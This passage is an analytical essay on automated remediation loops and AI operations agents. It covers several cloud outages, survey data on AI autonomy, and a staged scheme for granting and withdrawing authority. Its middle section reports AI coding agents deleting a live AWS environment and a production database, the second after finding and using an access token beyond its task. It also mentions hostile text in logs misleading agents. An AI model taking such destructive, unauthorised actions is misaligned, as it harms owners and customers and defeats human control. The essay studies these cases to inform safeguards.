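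A rate limit fixes this. If the autoscaler acts every two minutes, the effect of each change appears in its readings before it makes the next, and the number of copies stays at ten. Correcting only half the difference each minute also works, because the number then overshoots to 11 and settles at about ten. Asking an engineer to approve each change would help mainly by slowing the loop, since an engineer who saw the same old reading could easily approve the four unnecessary copies.

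Several loops can overshoot together even when their measurements are current. Belter and Głąbowski describe a traffic surge that leads one controller to reroute traffic, another to add computing resources and a third to adjust radio capacity. Each action changes the conditions the other controllers are responding to. If each controller tries to remove the whole shortage, the network ends up with too much capacity, and all of them may then cut back at once.

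A real oscillation occurred later in the AWS outage. The Network Load Balancer service removes machines from DNS when they fail a health check and restores them when they pass the next one. After the EC2 failure, new virtual machines were entering service before their network settings had reached them. Healthy machines therefore failed some checks and passed others, and the service kept removing and restoring them. The readings were current, unlike the autoscaler's, but they came from machines whose connections were not ready.

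The alternating results added to the load on the health-check system and slowed it down, which triggered a larger automatic response that took capacity in whole groups of data centres out of service. Some applications no longer had enough healthy machines to carry their traffic. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the response, which brought the healthy machines back and resolved the connection errors. They switched it on again that afternoon.

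AWS responded with a rate limit it calls velocity control, which restricts how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed checks trigger the larger response. The limit would probably have reduced the connection errors, but individual machines would still have gone in and out of service. To prevent that, the envelope would also need a precondition that a new machine's network settings have arrived before its first health check. Requiring an engineer's approval would suit this loop badly, because customers would stay connected to machines that really had failed during the wait for approval.

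### A correct repair, repeated until capacity runs out

Suppose that on a quieter day the payment service's six copies share 480 requests a second. Each can still handle 100, but responds slowly above 90. A loop takes any slow copy out of service for a ten-minute restart. One copy develops a fault, and the loop correctly removes it.

| Copies in service | Requests per copy each second | Share of capacity used |
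|---|---|---|
| 6 | 80 | 80% |
| 5 | 96 | 96% |
| 4 | 120 | 120% |
| 3 | 160 | 160% |

The other five copies now receive 96 requests a second each and slow down. The loop treats the slowness as another fault and removes a second copy, which overloads the remaining four. Every further restart follows the rule and makes the shortage worse.

The earlier condition that at least five copies must stay in service would stop this after the first restart. Customers would get slow responses for ten minutes, but the service would handle every request. Allowing only one restart at a time would have the same effect, as long as each copy came back. If restarted copies stay broken, a limit of three restarts an hour only delays the collapse, so a minimum number of working copies is the safer limit.

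Microsoft's Azure cloud had a failure of this kind on 29 February 2012. According to Microsoft, software inside each new virtual machine created a security certificate valid for one year. Certificates created that day would have expired on 29 February 2013, a date that does not exist. New virtual machines therefore could not start properly, and Azure's software classified their servers as faulty.

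Azure then applied its standard repair, service healing, which moves virtual machines from a faulty server to healthy ones. Starting a virtual machine on its new server required a new certificate, so the same bug occurred there. The controller marked that server as faulty too and moved its virtual machines to other servers.

Such a failure can spread quickly. Suppose a cluster has 1,000 servers, and each faulty server moves ten virtual machines to ten healthy servers. The number of faulty servers grows from one to 11 after the first round of moves and to 111 after the second, and the third round can reach all the rest.

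Microsoft says that Azure's controller disabled service healing in a cluster, and stopped the software updates it had started itself, once the number of servers marked faulty there reached a threshold. In the invented cluster, a threshold of 50 would stop the repair from spreading further during the second round. Such a threshold could not prevent the outage, though, because the certificates would still fail.

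An engineer asked to approve the first move would have had good reason to agree. Approval might have helped after a dozen similar requests, if one person saw them all and recognised the pattern. It would be better for the system to stop moving virtual machines when servers that have just received them start to fail. In the example, that would stop the spread at 11 servers.

The October 2025 outage included a milder version. Redshift, an AWS service for analysing large datasets, automatically replaces a server whose credentials have expired. The replacements needed new EC2 machines, which AWS could not launch that morning. AWS reports that the blocked replacements left some customers' clusters unable to answer queries. At 6:45 a.m., engineers stepped in to stop the backlog growing. More of those clusters would probably have stayed available if the loop had waited for a replacement to be ready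 before taking a working server out of use.

### A check fails and a command reaches everything

Limits like these protect a system only if the program that enforces them works. On 4 October 2021, Facebook disconnected its own data centres from the internet because such a program had a bug.

According to Facebook (2021), the outage began during routine maintenance of the backbone, the private network that links its data centres. A command meant to assess the backbone's available capacity worldwide instead took down all its connections. Facebook's tool for auditing such commands should have stopped it, but a bug let it through.

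An automatic response then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller facilities contain the DNS servers that translate its web names into addresses. If these servers cannot reach the data centres, they stop announcing their location to the internet. This makes sense when one facility has a bad connection, because the others can answer instead. But every facility lost its connection at once, so all the servers withdrew their announcements. They were still running, but nobody outside could reach them. According to Data Center Frontier's *Facebook*, outside analysts at first concentrated on these withdrawals, which were visible in public internet records, although the backbone failure had caused them.

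A rule that some facilities must always stay reachable would have kept DNS working. Facebook's apps would still have been down because they needed the backbone, but the rule might have saved some of the internal tools that engineers needed for the repair, many of which broke when DNS failed. The engineers had also lost their normal and backup network access, so they could not undo the change remotely.

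Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down. Once they had reconnected the backbone, they restored services gradually, because power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts and a sudden return of traffic could have endangered anything from electrical equipment to caches. Facebook credits regular drills for the smooth restart, although it had never rehearsed losing the whole backbone.

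A person apparently issued the command, since the company describes this maintenance as work its engineers do. This suggests that an action is not safe just because a human initiates it. Whoever issued the command presumably expected a measurement, and could not prevent an effect they did not foresee. A reviewer asked to approve the command would probably also have seen a routine request, and might have relied on the audit tool to catch any danger. Approval would have helped only if the reviewer had some independent way to see what the command would do.

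Tighter limits on what the command could do look more promising. If it needed only to read the state of the network, an account without write authority could have run it safely. Limiting changes to one part of the backbone at a time would also have kept most data centres connected, as long as the limit did not depend on the faulty audit tool. These judgements are tentative because the details remain secret. When Communications of the ACM asked about the tool, Facebook said it had nothing to add to its published account.

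Checks can also fail by returning a wrong answer. During the 2025 outage, AWS's website for support cases moved to another region as planned. The website was designed to bypass its account-checking system if that system didn't respond, but the system responded with invalid answers, and the website locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours. A team that tests a check only by switching it off would miss this kind of failure.

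### An agent holds wider permission than its task needs

Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, was involved in an AWS interruption in December 2025, but the company and the press disagree about its role. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro change a system used by customers. Reuters's summary of the story says the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* says that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people and that AWS never published its internal report. A senior employee quoted in The Stack told the newspaper that the engineers had let the agent work "without intervention" and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

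Amazon replied that the cause was user error in the form of misconfigured access controls, not AI. It said the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. The company also said the "brief" interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. The Decoder reports that Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them.

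The two explanations of the cause are largely compatible. The role made the deletion possible, and according to the newspaper, the agent chose it. Amazon did not say in its published reply whether Kiro deleted anything. The company is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, but a person might not have chosen to. Its remark about how often mistakes happen is hard to assess without figures for people and agents doing similar work.

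It is also disputed whether there was a second AI-related outage. Amazon calls the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". But The Decoder quotes the company as saying that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", which suggests that something did happen internally.

On either account of the cause, a role without permission to delete the environment would almost certainly have prevented the interruption. An approval gate would probably have worked too, since a proposal to delete a live environment is easy to notice, although tired reviewers sometimes approve obvious mistakes. A rate limit would have done little against a single deletion. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, but The Stack notes that the company did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. Reviewing access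 rather than each action could also miss a deletion that the agent decides on only after it gets access.

A database deletion in April 2026 is better documented, because both companies published accounts. PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental businesses and kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that he was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it found a mismatched credential and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It then found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a single delete command. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

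Crane had not meant to give the agent any authority over production. He had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he did not know it could also delete data. Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token gave access to everything in the account. The agent's real envelope therefore included whatever it could do with any credential it could find. False or hostile text in logs can also mislead an agent into misusing such access. Bilal and colleagues include this danger in their threat model as compromised operational evidence.

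When Crane asked why the agent had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed safety rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of the agent's reasons, because a model can produce a plausible explanation for an action regardless of what led to it. Crane's observation that written instructions did not prevent the deletion is more useful, because it supports setting limits through permissions instead.

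Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane says every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating them did not make the right choice obvious. They may disagree partly because they mean different things by "narrower". Those tokens limit where the holder can act, while Crane also wanted to limit which operations it could perform. A token limited to the production environment, where his customers' domains presumably were, might still have let the agent delete the production database.

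They also give different accounts of the backups. Crane reported that the backups had disappeared with the volume, and he restored service from a three-month-old copy. He spent the Saturday helping car-rental firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site, and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway recovered the data, apparently in full. Crane's customers still spent a weekend without their recent bookings.

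Railway already had a safeguard that would have made recovery much easier. A person who deleted a volume through its dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but this window did not apply when a program sent the same request directly. The gap had affected at least one other customer before. In a support thread titled *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee told a user who wanted data restored from 13 April that direct requests bypassed the 48-hour window. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the same window for direct requests.

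Even with the delay, the deletion would have taken PocketOS offline until somebody reversed it. A token that allowed only changes to domains would have prevented the deletion, unless the agent had found another token. An approval request sent to Crane by email or text message would probably also have prevented it, if the request had made clear that the volume held production data. Asking whoever sent the command to type the volume's name would have been a much weaker safeguard, because the agent could have typed it. Limiting deletions per hour would have made no difference, since the agent needed only one.

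## How often are systems allowed to act alone, and on which tasks?

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used authority its owner had never meant to give it. Companies seldom publish what authority they do mean to give, so nobody has a full count of the systems that may change a live service without human approval. The partial evidence comes from researchers, who describe what their own systems can do, and from surveys, in which IT staff report what their employers use and what they would accept. The research suggests that very few language-model systems act alone, while one survey suggests that about half of the companies using AI in network operations already have agents in production. These findings differ mostly because they count different things.

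### What the published systems do

Zhao and colleagues sorted 22 language-model systems by level of authority. Fourteen give advice, six investigate with read-only access, and two, Nissist and STRATUS, act in bounded closed loops. None works at the supervised level, where a system carries out an action after a person approves it. The table groups the 22 systems by the incident stage each one handles.

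| Stage | L1: advice | L2: read-only investigation | L3: supervised | L4: bounded closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Triage | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finding the faulty component | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagnosis | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mitigation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

More than half of the systems diagnose faults. Only four deal with mitigation, the one stage where any of them can change a service.

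Zhao and colleagues searched for systems in research databases and conference proceedings up to August 2026 and followed citations from earlier surveys. They accepted peer-reviewed papers and preprints that described a method or an industrial system in enough detail, and rejected claims that appeared only in marketing. They included a system in the audit only if its evaluation showed which stage it handled and what authority it used.

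A system's level depends on the strongest behaviour that its evaluation tested, whatever its designers intend. For example, one system writes repair scripts for Ansible, a common automation tool. The scripts are suited to supervised execution, but the researchers tested only whether the scripts worked, so the system counts as a copilot. If an evaluation covered two neighbouring levels, the system goes into the higher one. LLexus, which drafts repairs from runbooks while a person makes every change, counts as an investigator.

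The audit counts published systems rather than installations, so RCAgent, which is part of a workflow at Alibaba Cloud, and STRATUS, which has only benchmark results, each count once. Its figure of two systems out of 22 therefore cannot show what share of companies let AI act alone. Zhao and colleagues also left out some investigators that they discuss, such as KRCA and OpsAgent, and closed loops without a language model, such as Narya. Thirteen of the 22 systems date from 2023 or 2024 and only one from 2026, so most were designed around much weaker models than companies can use now.

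### Seven surveys and what they asked

The research firms TheCube Research, EMA and IDC ran three of the main surveys. Bob Laliberte of TheCube Research described his survey to TechTarget. *AI-Driven NetOps* (McGillicuddy, 2026) gives the full results of the EMA survey, in which 31% of IT professionals completely trusted their AI tools. TechTarget's *10 insights on AI adoption in network operations* (2026) summarises the IDC survey.

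Companies that sell network equipment or monitoring software published the other four. Cisco's *The Impact of Agentic AI on Network Operations* (2026) previews a study that the research firm Omdia helped develop, and *80% of network pros are OK with giving AI an autonomous role* (Desmond, 2026) reports more of its results. ITPro's *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations* covers a Riverbed survey. Extreme Networks' *State of AI for Networking 2026* (2026) is based on a survey of executives, and the company's Markus Nispel gives more figures from the company's research in *Balancing trust and control to unlock AI-powered networking* (2026). The fourth is Dynatrace's *Autonomous operations hits an inflection point* (2026).

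| Survey | Sponsor | Respondents and date | Question | Answer | Use or wish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheCube Research | None named | 330 IT professionals, May 2026 | How do you use AI in networking decisions? | Alerts only, 1.2%; recommendations only, 10%; recommendations with manually triggered automation, 60%; autonomous actions, 28.5% | Use |
| EMA | Gigamon and Broadcom distribute it | 458 IT professionals, November 2025 | How ready is your organisation to let its AI network tools act without human involvement? | Want this extensively, 47.6%; only for low-risk operations, 50%; not at all, 2% | Wish |
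| IDC | None named | 516 respondents, April 2026 | Which AI network tools do you prefer? | Tools that choose and execute actions, 46%; tools that only guide, 41% | Wish |
| Omdia | Cisco | 1,000 or 1,396 respondents, 2026 | Do you have agentic AI in production? | Yes, 51% | Use |
| Omdia | Cisco | The same | How much autonomy are you comfortable with? | High, but with human approval, 56%; full, without oversight, 24% | Wish |
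| Riverbed | Riverbed | IT managers and technology leaders, number and date not reported | Would your organisation let AI make operational decisions without human approval? | No, 77% | Wish |
| Extreme Networks | Extreme Networks | 200 technology executives, 2026 | Would you trust AI agents without human oversight? | For specific, narrow actions, 89%; for all decisions, 10% | Wish |
| Dynatrace | Dynatrace | 919 leaders responsible for agentic AI, 2026 | How many of your agents' decisions does a person verify? | 69% | Use |

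The questions are paraphrases, and in most cases the sponsor or the press published only the answers. EMA did print its question. It asked how ready the organisation was, but every possible answer except "Don't know" began "We want to" or "We don't want to", so respondents could only say what they wanted or didn't want. McGillicuddy accordingly describes the 47.6% as "interested" in extensive closed loops, but Broadcom, in its summary of the same survey, calls them "ready to implement it extensively".

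### What companies use now

TheCube's survey is the most direct evidence about current practice. Laliberte said his earlier surveys usually found about 20% of respondents using AI for alerts, 60% for recommendations and 20% for autonomous actions. The new survey had a separate option for recommendations with manually triggered automation, which may account for some of the fall in recommendations alone. That extra option can't easily explain the rise in autonomous actions from about 20% to 28.5%, which is also larger than the sampling error of about five points expected in a random sample of 330.

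But these are percentages of respondents, not of actions. A respondent whose company lets software restart one kind of wireless access point could give the same answer as one whose company lets software repair most network faults.

The most common answer among TheCube's respondents, manually triggered automation, is closest to supervised operation. Zhao and colleagues, whose audit of the research is the best available, found no systems at that level. A likely reason is that researchers can test a diagnosis or an unattended repair with software alone, but a fair test of supervised operation also needs engineers to approve or reject the proposals.

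Cisco's 51% figure is less clear because Desmond and Cisco describe it differently. Desmond reports that 51% of respondents use agentic tools in production to take corrective action instead of just giving advice. Cisco makes the weaker claim that 51% of organisations already using AI "have agentic AI in production". Desmond also reports that three-quarters of respondents use AI for network operations, so if Cisco's version is right, only about 38% of all the organisations surveyed have agentic AI in production.

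The two accounts also give different sample sizes. Three-quarters of 1,396 is 1,047, so the "1,000" might refer only to the respondents who use AI, but neither account says this.

A company can have an AI agent in production without letting it act alone. Cisco's *From signal to action* explains that the company's agents identify likely causes and propose next steps. They can execute only the types of action that the customer has approved, and they send riskier changes through further controls. If a customer has approved none, the agents in production only diagnose and recommend.

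Dynatrace's figure is the only one in the table that concerns decisions instead of people or companies. If people verify 69% of agents' decisions, 31% go unverified. The share of changes that agents make alone may differ from 31%, because many of the unverified decisions may be about which log to read or how to label an alert. People may also verify a decision after the agent has acted, since the methods that Dynatrace lists include examining logs. The survey covered only people who already run agent projects, many of which are in software engineering or customer support. Among these early adopters, 13% rely entirely on fully autonomous agents, and 64% use a mixture of autonomous and supervised ones.

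IDC found that companies had automated about 20% of network tasks on average in 2024. A year later, the figure was 31% for office and branch networks and 23% for data centres and cloud networks. TechTarget does not separate tasks that software starts by itself from those an engineer starts, so the share of work in closed loops could be much smaller.

Some widely quoted figures are of little help here because they combine use with intention. TechTarget cites an Omdia survey of 400 IT and security professionals in which 81% were using, piloting or planning to use AI agents in IT operations. Gartner (2025) found that 15% of IT application leaders were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the first covers agents with any level of authority and the second only fully autonomous ones. Gartner also surveyed people who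 manage business applications, not networks.

### What would people accept?

Support for autonomy depends mostly on how much of it the survey question offers. When respondents can limit the system to certain actions, 98% accept autonomy in EMA's survey, 89% in Extreme Networks' and 82% in Cisco's. When the question is about autonomy in general, support falls to 24% in Cisco's survey, at most 23% in Riverbed's and 10% in Extreme Networks'. EMA's 47.6% for the answer "extensively" is between the two groups, probably because "extensively" does not mean everywhere, and the only other way to express interest was to choose low-risk operations.

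Riverbed and Cisco both found that about three quarters of respondents favoured keeping human oversight of AI. In Riverbed's survey, 77% said their organisations did not want AI to make operational decisions without human approval. Cisco's headline figure, that 80% were comfortable with "high or full autonomy", appears to contradict this, but it includes the 56% of respondents who would still require a human to approve the actions. Only 24% would do without oversight.

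Many respondents evidently use "autonomous" loosely. In Riverbed's survey, 90% wanted to use agentic AI for autonomous IT operations within two years. If all respondents answered both this question and the one about approval, at least 67% wanted autonomous operations but did not want decisions made without approval. Most of these respondents want what Zhao and colleagues call supervised operation.

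In EMA's survey, more than half of the respondents who wanted extensive closed loops did not completely trust their AI tools. Of all respondents, 47.6% wanted such loops, but only about 22% both wanted them and completely trusted their tools. That 22% made up 69% of the people with complete trust. Forty-seven per cent of all respondents also said that their tools gave mistaken insights somewhat or very often.

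Letting AI act alone can be reasonable if people make more mistakes than the software does. A manager at an energy company told McGillicuddy that human error caused all of its network outages, so he would like AI to take over that part of the work. But he described one outage, caused by a faulty firewall rule, that took several people to resolve, and he doubted AI could have prevented it. An architect at a media company wanted AI to identify the problem and suggest a solution, but was "not ready for AI to go loose and fix the problem".

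### How much do sponsors affect the results?

Each sponsor's survey supports what the company sells, but the sponsors benefit from different answers. Cisco, which sells agents for network operations, claims in its summary that the industry has stopped debating whether AI will run the network. Riverbed and Dynatrace sell monitoring software, so they can benefit from distrust of AI as well as enthusiasm for it, and both present better monitoring as part of the remedy. Extreme Networks recommends "guided autonomy", in which AI handles routine tasks and people keep the critical decisions.

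The near-identical results from Cisco and Riverbed suggest that sponsorship affects the choice of headline more than the answers. Sponsorship can also affect how a company summarises the answers. Cisco states that all 1,396 respondents agreed on the conditions for trusting AI, including approval gates. This is hard to reconcile with 24% accepting full autonomy without human oversight, unless those respondents want gates for only some changes.

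Survey results may depend as much on who responds as on who sponsors the survey. Extreme Networks surveyed only executives, and Dynatrace only leaders responsible for agentic AI. In EMA's survey, engineers and architects were more likely than managers and executives to notice the AI's mistakes. Riverbed found that 42% of all respondents were confident in their employer's governance of AI, compared with 36% of technical specialists. Only 17% of the specialists expected fully autonomous agents to become a large part of operations in the next few years. Surveys of executives therefore probably overstate how much autonomy the people who run networks would accept. The difference may depend on the job, though, since EMA found network engineers more open to closed loops than security staff.

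### Why might agents do under 1% of the work?

The lowest estimate is from the research firm Gartner, whose May 2026 market guide puts the share of "network runtime activities" that AI agents execute at "less than 1% in early 2026", as quoted by NetBrain (2026), which sells network automation software. This could be right even if a large share of companies have agents in production, because whether a company has an agent, whether it is willing to use it, and how much of the work the agent does are separate measures.

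Let *a* be the share of companies that have an agent in production, *s* the share of network activities that the agent handles in those companies, and *e* the share of these that it executes itself. If all the companies have equally busy networks, the share of all activities that agents execute is

*a* × *s* × *e*.

Cisco's results suggest that *a* is about 38%. Suppose that the agents handle 10% of activities in those companies and execute a quarter of what they handle, leaving the rest to engineers. Then agents execute

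0.38 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.0095,

or just under 1% of all activities. The 10% and the quarter are invented, but they are not unusually low for a new tool that mostly makes recommendations. Willingness does not appear in the formula. If 89% of executives would trust an agent with narrow actions but their companies have not yet granted it any, *e* is still zero.

Gartner's estimate of under 1% also leaves out most existing automation, because it covers only agents. NTT DATA's *How agentic NetOps will redefine network operations* quotes a separate Gartner estimate that companies have automated only one-third of network tasks. Ordinary scripts and controllers presumably do nearly all of that work, some of it in closed loops, so software probably acts alone more often than the first estimate suggests.

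Other Gartner estimates are harder to reconcile with the surveys because they count organisations, as Cisco does. NTT DATA also quotes a Gartner estimate that less than 1% of organisations have adopted agentic network operations. Itential's *Gartner predicts 2026 AI agents will reshape infrastructure operations* puts the share of enterprises using agentic AI in infrastructure operations at under 5% in 2025. NetBrain's *The Substitution Decision* reports that "nearly 0%" of organisations used agentic network operations with minimal human involvement in 2025.

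Adoption has probably grown since those estimates, but a rise from under 5% to 38% in about a year would be remarkably fast. Different definitions more likely explain most of the gap. Gartner's *Market Guide for Agentic NetOps Software* (2026) separates agentic systems from AIOps and AI assistants, while survey respondents may count any product whose vendor calls it an agent.

The vendors that quote these estimates also have a reason to choose them, since a very small current share makes the predicted growth look dramatic. NetBrain also quotes a forecast that agents will be the most common way of executing network activities by 2030. Itential's page cites a Gartner prediction that the share of IT operations workflows with a human in the loop will fall from 95% in 2025 to 40% by 2028. These forecasts are not evidence of how much authority agents have now.

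### Which tasks have companies handed over?

Survey respondents usually name broad categories of task. Executives told Extreme Networks that they were already handing performance optimisation, security automation and troubleshooting to agents. IDC's respondents also named tasks such as configuration management, compliance monitoring and network design. "Troubleshooting" could mean reading logs or rebooting a router, so it is hard to tell from these lists whether agents are allowed to make changes, and accounts from individual operators are more useful.

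T-Mobile, a US mobile operator, uses AI to adjust antennas automatically when nearby sites go down, so that the working sites cover part of the gap. According to Reuters' *AT&T, T-Mobile tighten AI guardrails as autonomous networks remain years away*, the company says that during a winter storm in January 2026 its system restored coverage to about 66% of customers within an hour and 90% within eight hours. Most had service again before the power returned. The company does not compare this with a similar storm without the system, so the system's effect is uncertain. But adjusting antennas is a good candidate for a closed loop, because a storm can disable many sites at once, when engineers have the least time to approve each adjustment.

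AT&T's software analyses trouble tickets to find possible fixes. It carries out the repair automatically "in some cases", though the company does not specify which.

Deutsche Telekom's *AI agents for mobile network* (2025) describes a newer system, RAN Guardian, built with Google's Gemini 2.5 model. (RAN stands for radio access network, the part of a mobile network that connects to phones.) It prepares the network for public events in three steps:

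1. One agent searches public websites and social media for upcoming events in Germany, and estimates their size and location.
2. A second checks whether nearby antennas can handle the expected traffic, and recommends changes if they cannot.
3. A third carries out the changes, for example by reallocating capacity or adjusting settings, and records the results.

Deutsche Telekom says the system takes corrective action autonomously and cuts work that took about an hour to a few minutes. It does not report how often the changes helped or how often staff intervened. The first step carries an unusual risk, because anyone can post about an event that does not exist. The company says the agent verifies what it finds. Acting on a false post would probably waste some capacity but not disconnect anyone.

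Together with the systems in earlier sections, these accounts give the following list of tasks that software carries out in production.

| Task | Operator | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Covering for failed mobile sites | T-Mobile | Adjusts nearby antennas |
| Resolving trouble tickets | AT&T | Makes some repairs |
| Preparing for public events | Deutsche Telekom | Reallocates capacity or changes settings |
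| Countering weather effects on radio signals | NBN Co | Generates and applies a fix |
| Protecting customers from failing hosts | Microsoft | Moves virtual machines or stops placing new ones on the host |
| Stopping faulty software updates | Microsoft | Halts the rollout |
| Repairing failed servers | Facebook | Runs a prepared repair or removes the server from service |
| Updating the addresses of cloud services | AWS | Changes DNS records |

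Most of the telecom tasks, like the older closed loops, recur often and have a limited set of possible actions. Few of the systems in the table depend on a language model. Deutsche Telekom's clearly does, but the systems at Facebook and AWS, and the original ones at Microsoft, are older kinds of automation. So the table is better evidence that companies trust software with these tasks than that they trust agents with them.

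People mostly keep control of decisions that are harder to limit. Nispel includes policy changes and security-sensitive actions in this group. An architect at a large retailer told McGillicuddy that he would not let AI decide on a configuration change, but that it could check the network before and after one. The rest of EMA's sample showed a similar preference. When asked which tasks they most wanted to improve with AI, 58% of respondents chose problem detection and 37% chose change and configuration management.

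The boundary isn't consistent, however. Nispel counts traffic routing as a routine or lower-risk task, although a bad routing change can disconnect a whole network. Executives in his company's survey hand security automation over to AI, while he would keep security-sensitive actions with people. The categories are probably too broad to define the boundary. Isolating one infected laptop and rewriting a company's firewall rules are both security tasks, but a mistake in the firewall rules could do far more harm.

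Whether a task is suitable for automation can also depend on the network. An architect whose company has 40,000 sites told McGillicuddy that full automation might work if all of them were identical. They are supposed to be, but people change the cabling or add unauthorised hardware, so a repair that works at one site may fail at another.

### How far have telecom operators got?

Telecom operators report their automation progress on TM Forum's scale from Level 0 to Level 5. NVIDIA's *How Telcos Build Autonomous Networks with Agentic AI* puts typical network automation at Levels 2 to 3, and only in selected parts of the network. NVIDIA sells technology for reaching the higher levels, so it has some interest in describing operators as early in the process. Its estimate is also a general description, not a count of operators at each level.

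A typical level of 2 or 3 is consistent with the Level 4 validations at NBN Co and Digital Nasional Berhad, because those cover particular operations and not whole networks. It also doesn't mean that people approve every change, since Level 2 already allows closed loops under fixed rules. An operator could therefore have let software adjust its antennas unattended for years and still report a low level.

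Operators do not expect to hand whole networks over to AI soon. AT&T's chief technology officer, Jeremy Legg, told Reuters in October 2026 that this was still "years away" because complex network problems need people. TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing* describes operators as using agents to analyse data, identify faults and recommend actions, while letting agents make decisions unattended remains a longer-term ambition.

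## How is authority granted, widened and withdrawn?

Companies that let software change a live service usually hand over one task at a time. Zhao and colleagues recommend a gradual handover: replay past incidents, run the system in shadow mode, let it carry out actions that people approve, and only then let it act without approval. A finer division has five stages after the replay: shadow mode, advice, execution after approval, execution with notice, and unattended execution.

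The payment company's restart can go through all five. In this example, the payment service is stateless. Orders and payments are stored in a separate database, so restarting a copy loses nothing that customers would miss. The company runs several such services and restarts about 20 copies a day. The earlier preconditions still apply, including memory use above 90% and five other healthy copies of the same service.

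### One restart, five stages

The thresholds in this table are illustrative, and a company would have to set its own.

| Stage | What the system does | Record that justifies the next stage | Event that sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Logs the restart it would have made | 600 proposals, at least 95% of them right, and none that breaks a precondition | A gap or change in the memory readings |
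| Advice | Proposes a restart, which an engineer runs | 200 restarts, with recovery after at least 98% | Engineers reject more than 10% of a week's proposals |
| Execution after approval | Restarts the copy once an engineer accepts | 300 restarts with no wrong target and no broken condition | One wrong target or broken condition |
| Execution with notice | Restarts the copy and tells an engineer at once | 600 restarts over at least 30 incidents, including a day of peak traffic, with no broken condition | One broken condition, or three failed restarts in a batch of 100 |
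| Unattended execution | Restarts the copy and logs it for a weekly review | Renewal every 90 days on the same terms | The same as for execution with notice |

The replay comes first because it carries no risk. Zhao and colleagues would use it to compare the system with fixed rules and with what engineers did at the time. They would look at whether the system was right, its evidence, the cost, the time taken and how often it declined to answer. The company doesn't need an agent if a fixed rule does as well.

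Shadow mode removes the benefit of hindsight, because nobody yet knows the cause of a live incident. Engineers should judge the proposals without reading the system's explanations, which might persuade them. The team can't find out whether a proposed restart works until the advice stage, when engineers carry out the restarts they agree with. Their agreement is weaker evidence at this stage because they see the proposal before making up their minds, so the team should count recoveries instead of acceptances.

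The approval stage tests the software that carries out approved actions. An engineer who reads a slightly ambiguous proposal will probably find the right copy, but a program restarts whichever copy the request names. The program also has to repeat its checks just before it acts, in case another copy has failed since the engineer approved the restart. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from cyber security agencies in five countries, describes a similar weakness in systems that check permissions only at start-up, where an attacker can exploit a stale "allow" decision.

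Under the earlier approval rule, a restart that can do at most $5,000 of harm never needed approval. But the $5,000 is a guess, and this stage is a low-risk way to test it. Five healthy copies are carrying the traffic, so waiting a few minutes does much less harm than it would while checkout is failing.

Under execution with notice, the engineer usually can't stop a restart that takes two minutes, but can stop the next one. This mode therefore suits actions where the company can tolerate the first mistake. The team could start during office hours, when somebody will read the message. It should count incidents as well as restarts, because restarts within one incident are not independent.

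The table requires 1,700 cases in total, which takes 85 days at 20 restarts a day. An action that comes up once a week would take almost 33 years. A rare action will therefore stay at advice or approval unless the company accepts far fewer cases.

### Taking authority back

A rule that withdraws authority after any failed restart would be too strict. If one restart in 200 fails, a run of 600 has a 5% chance of no failures, so even a good system would almost never get through the notice stage. Most failures are minor because when one copy does not come back, the others carry its traffic.

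A single broken condition, such as leaving only four copies in service, is enough to withdraw authority, because the checks should have made it impossible. For ordinary failures, the limit of three in a batch of 100 separates good systems from bad ones fairly well. A system that fails once in 200 restarts would reach the limit in about 1.4% of batches, while one whose failure rate had risen to 5% would reach it in about 88%.

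Sometimes the system should go back more than one stage. If it has been choosing the wrong copies, an engineer at an approval gate might notice. If the memory readings are wrong, an engineer who sees the same readings will approve the same mistakes, so the system should go back to shadow mode. Zhao and colleagues recommend returning to shadow mode when the coverage of the measurements changes or unsupported actions become more common. They would also monitor how often the system declines to act or rolls back, how often people override it, and what its investigations cost.

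It should be possible to withdraw an agent's authority without first holding a meeting. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend controls that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. They also recommend prohibiting agents from changing their own privileges, so a person has to restore any lost permissions.

The company also needs people who can take the work back. After a year of unattended restarts, withdrawing the system's authority gives the engineers 20 more tasks a day, some of them at night. If nobody has time for these, managers will be tempted to leave a system they doubt running. Doing the restarts by hand one day a month would show whether the staff can still handle them.

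### Why authority belongs to an action

Permission to act alone should cover a particular action under particular conditions, not a whole product or model. The 1,700 cases are evidence about one restart under certain conditions, not about whether the same agent can safely change a route or delete a log file. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues base promotion on the authority a system has exercised rather than on its model's capability.

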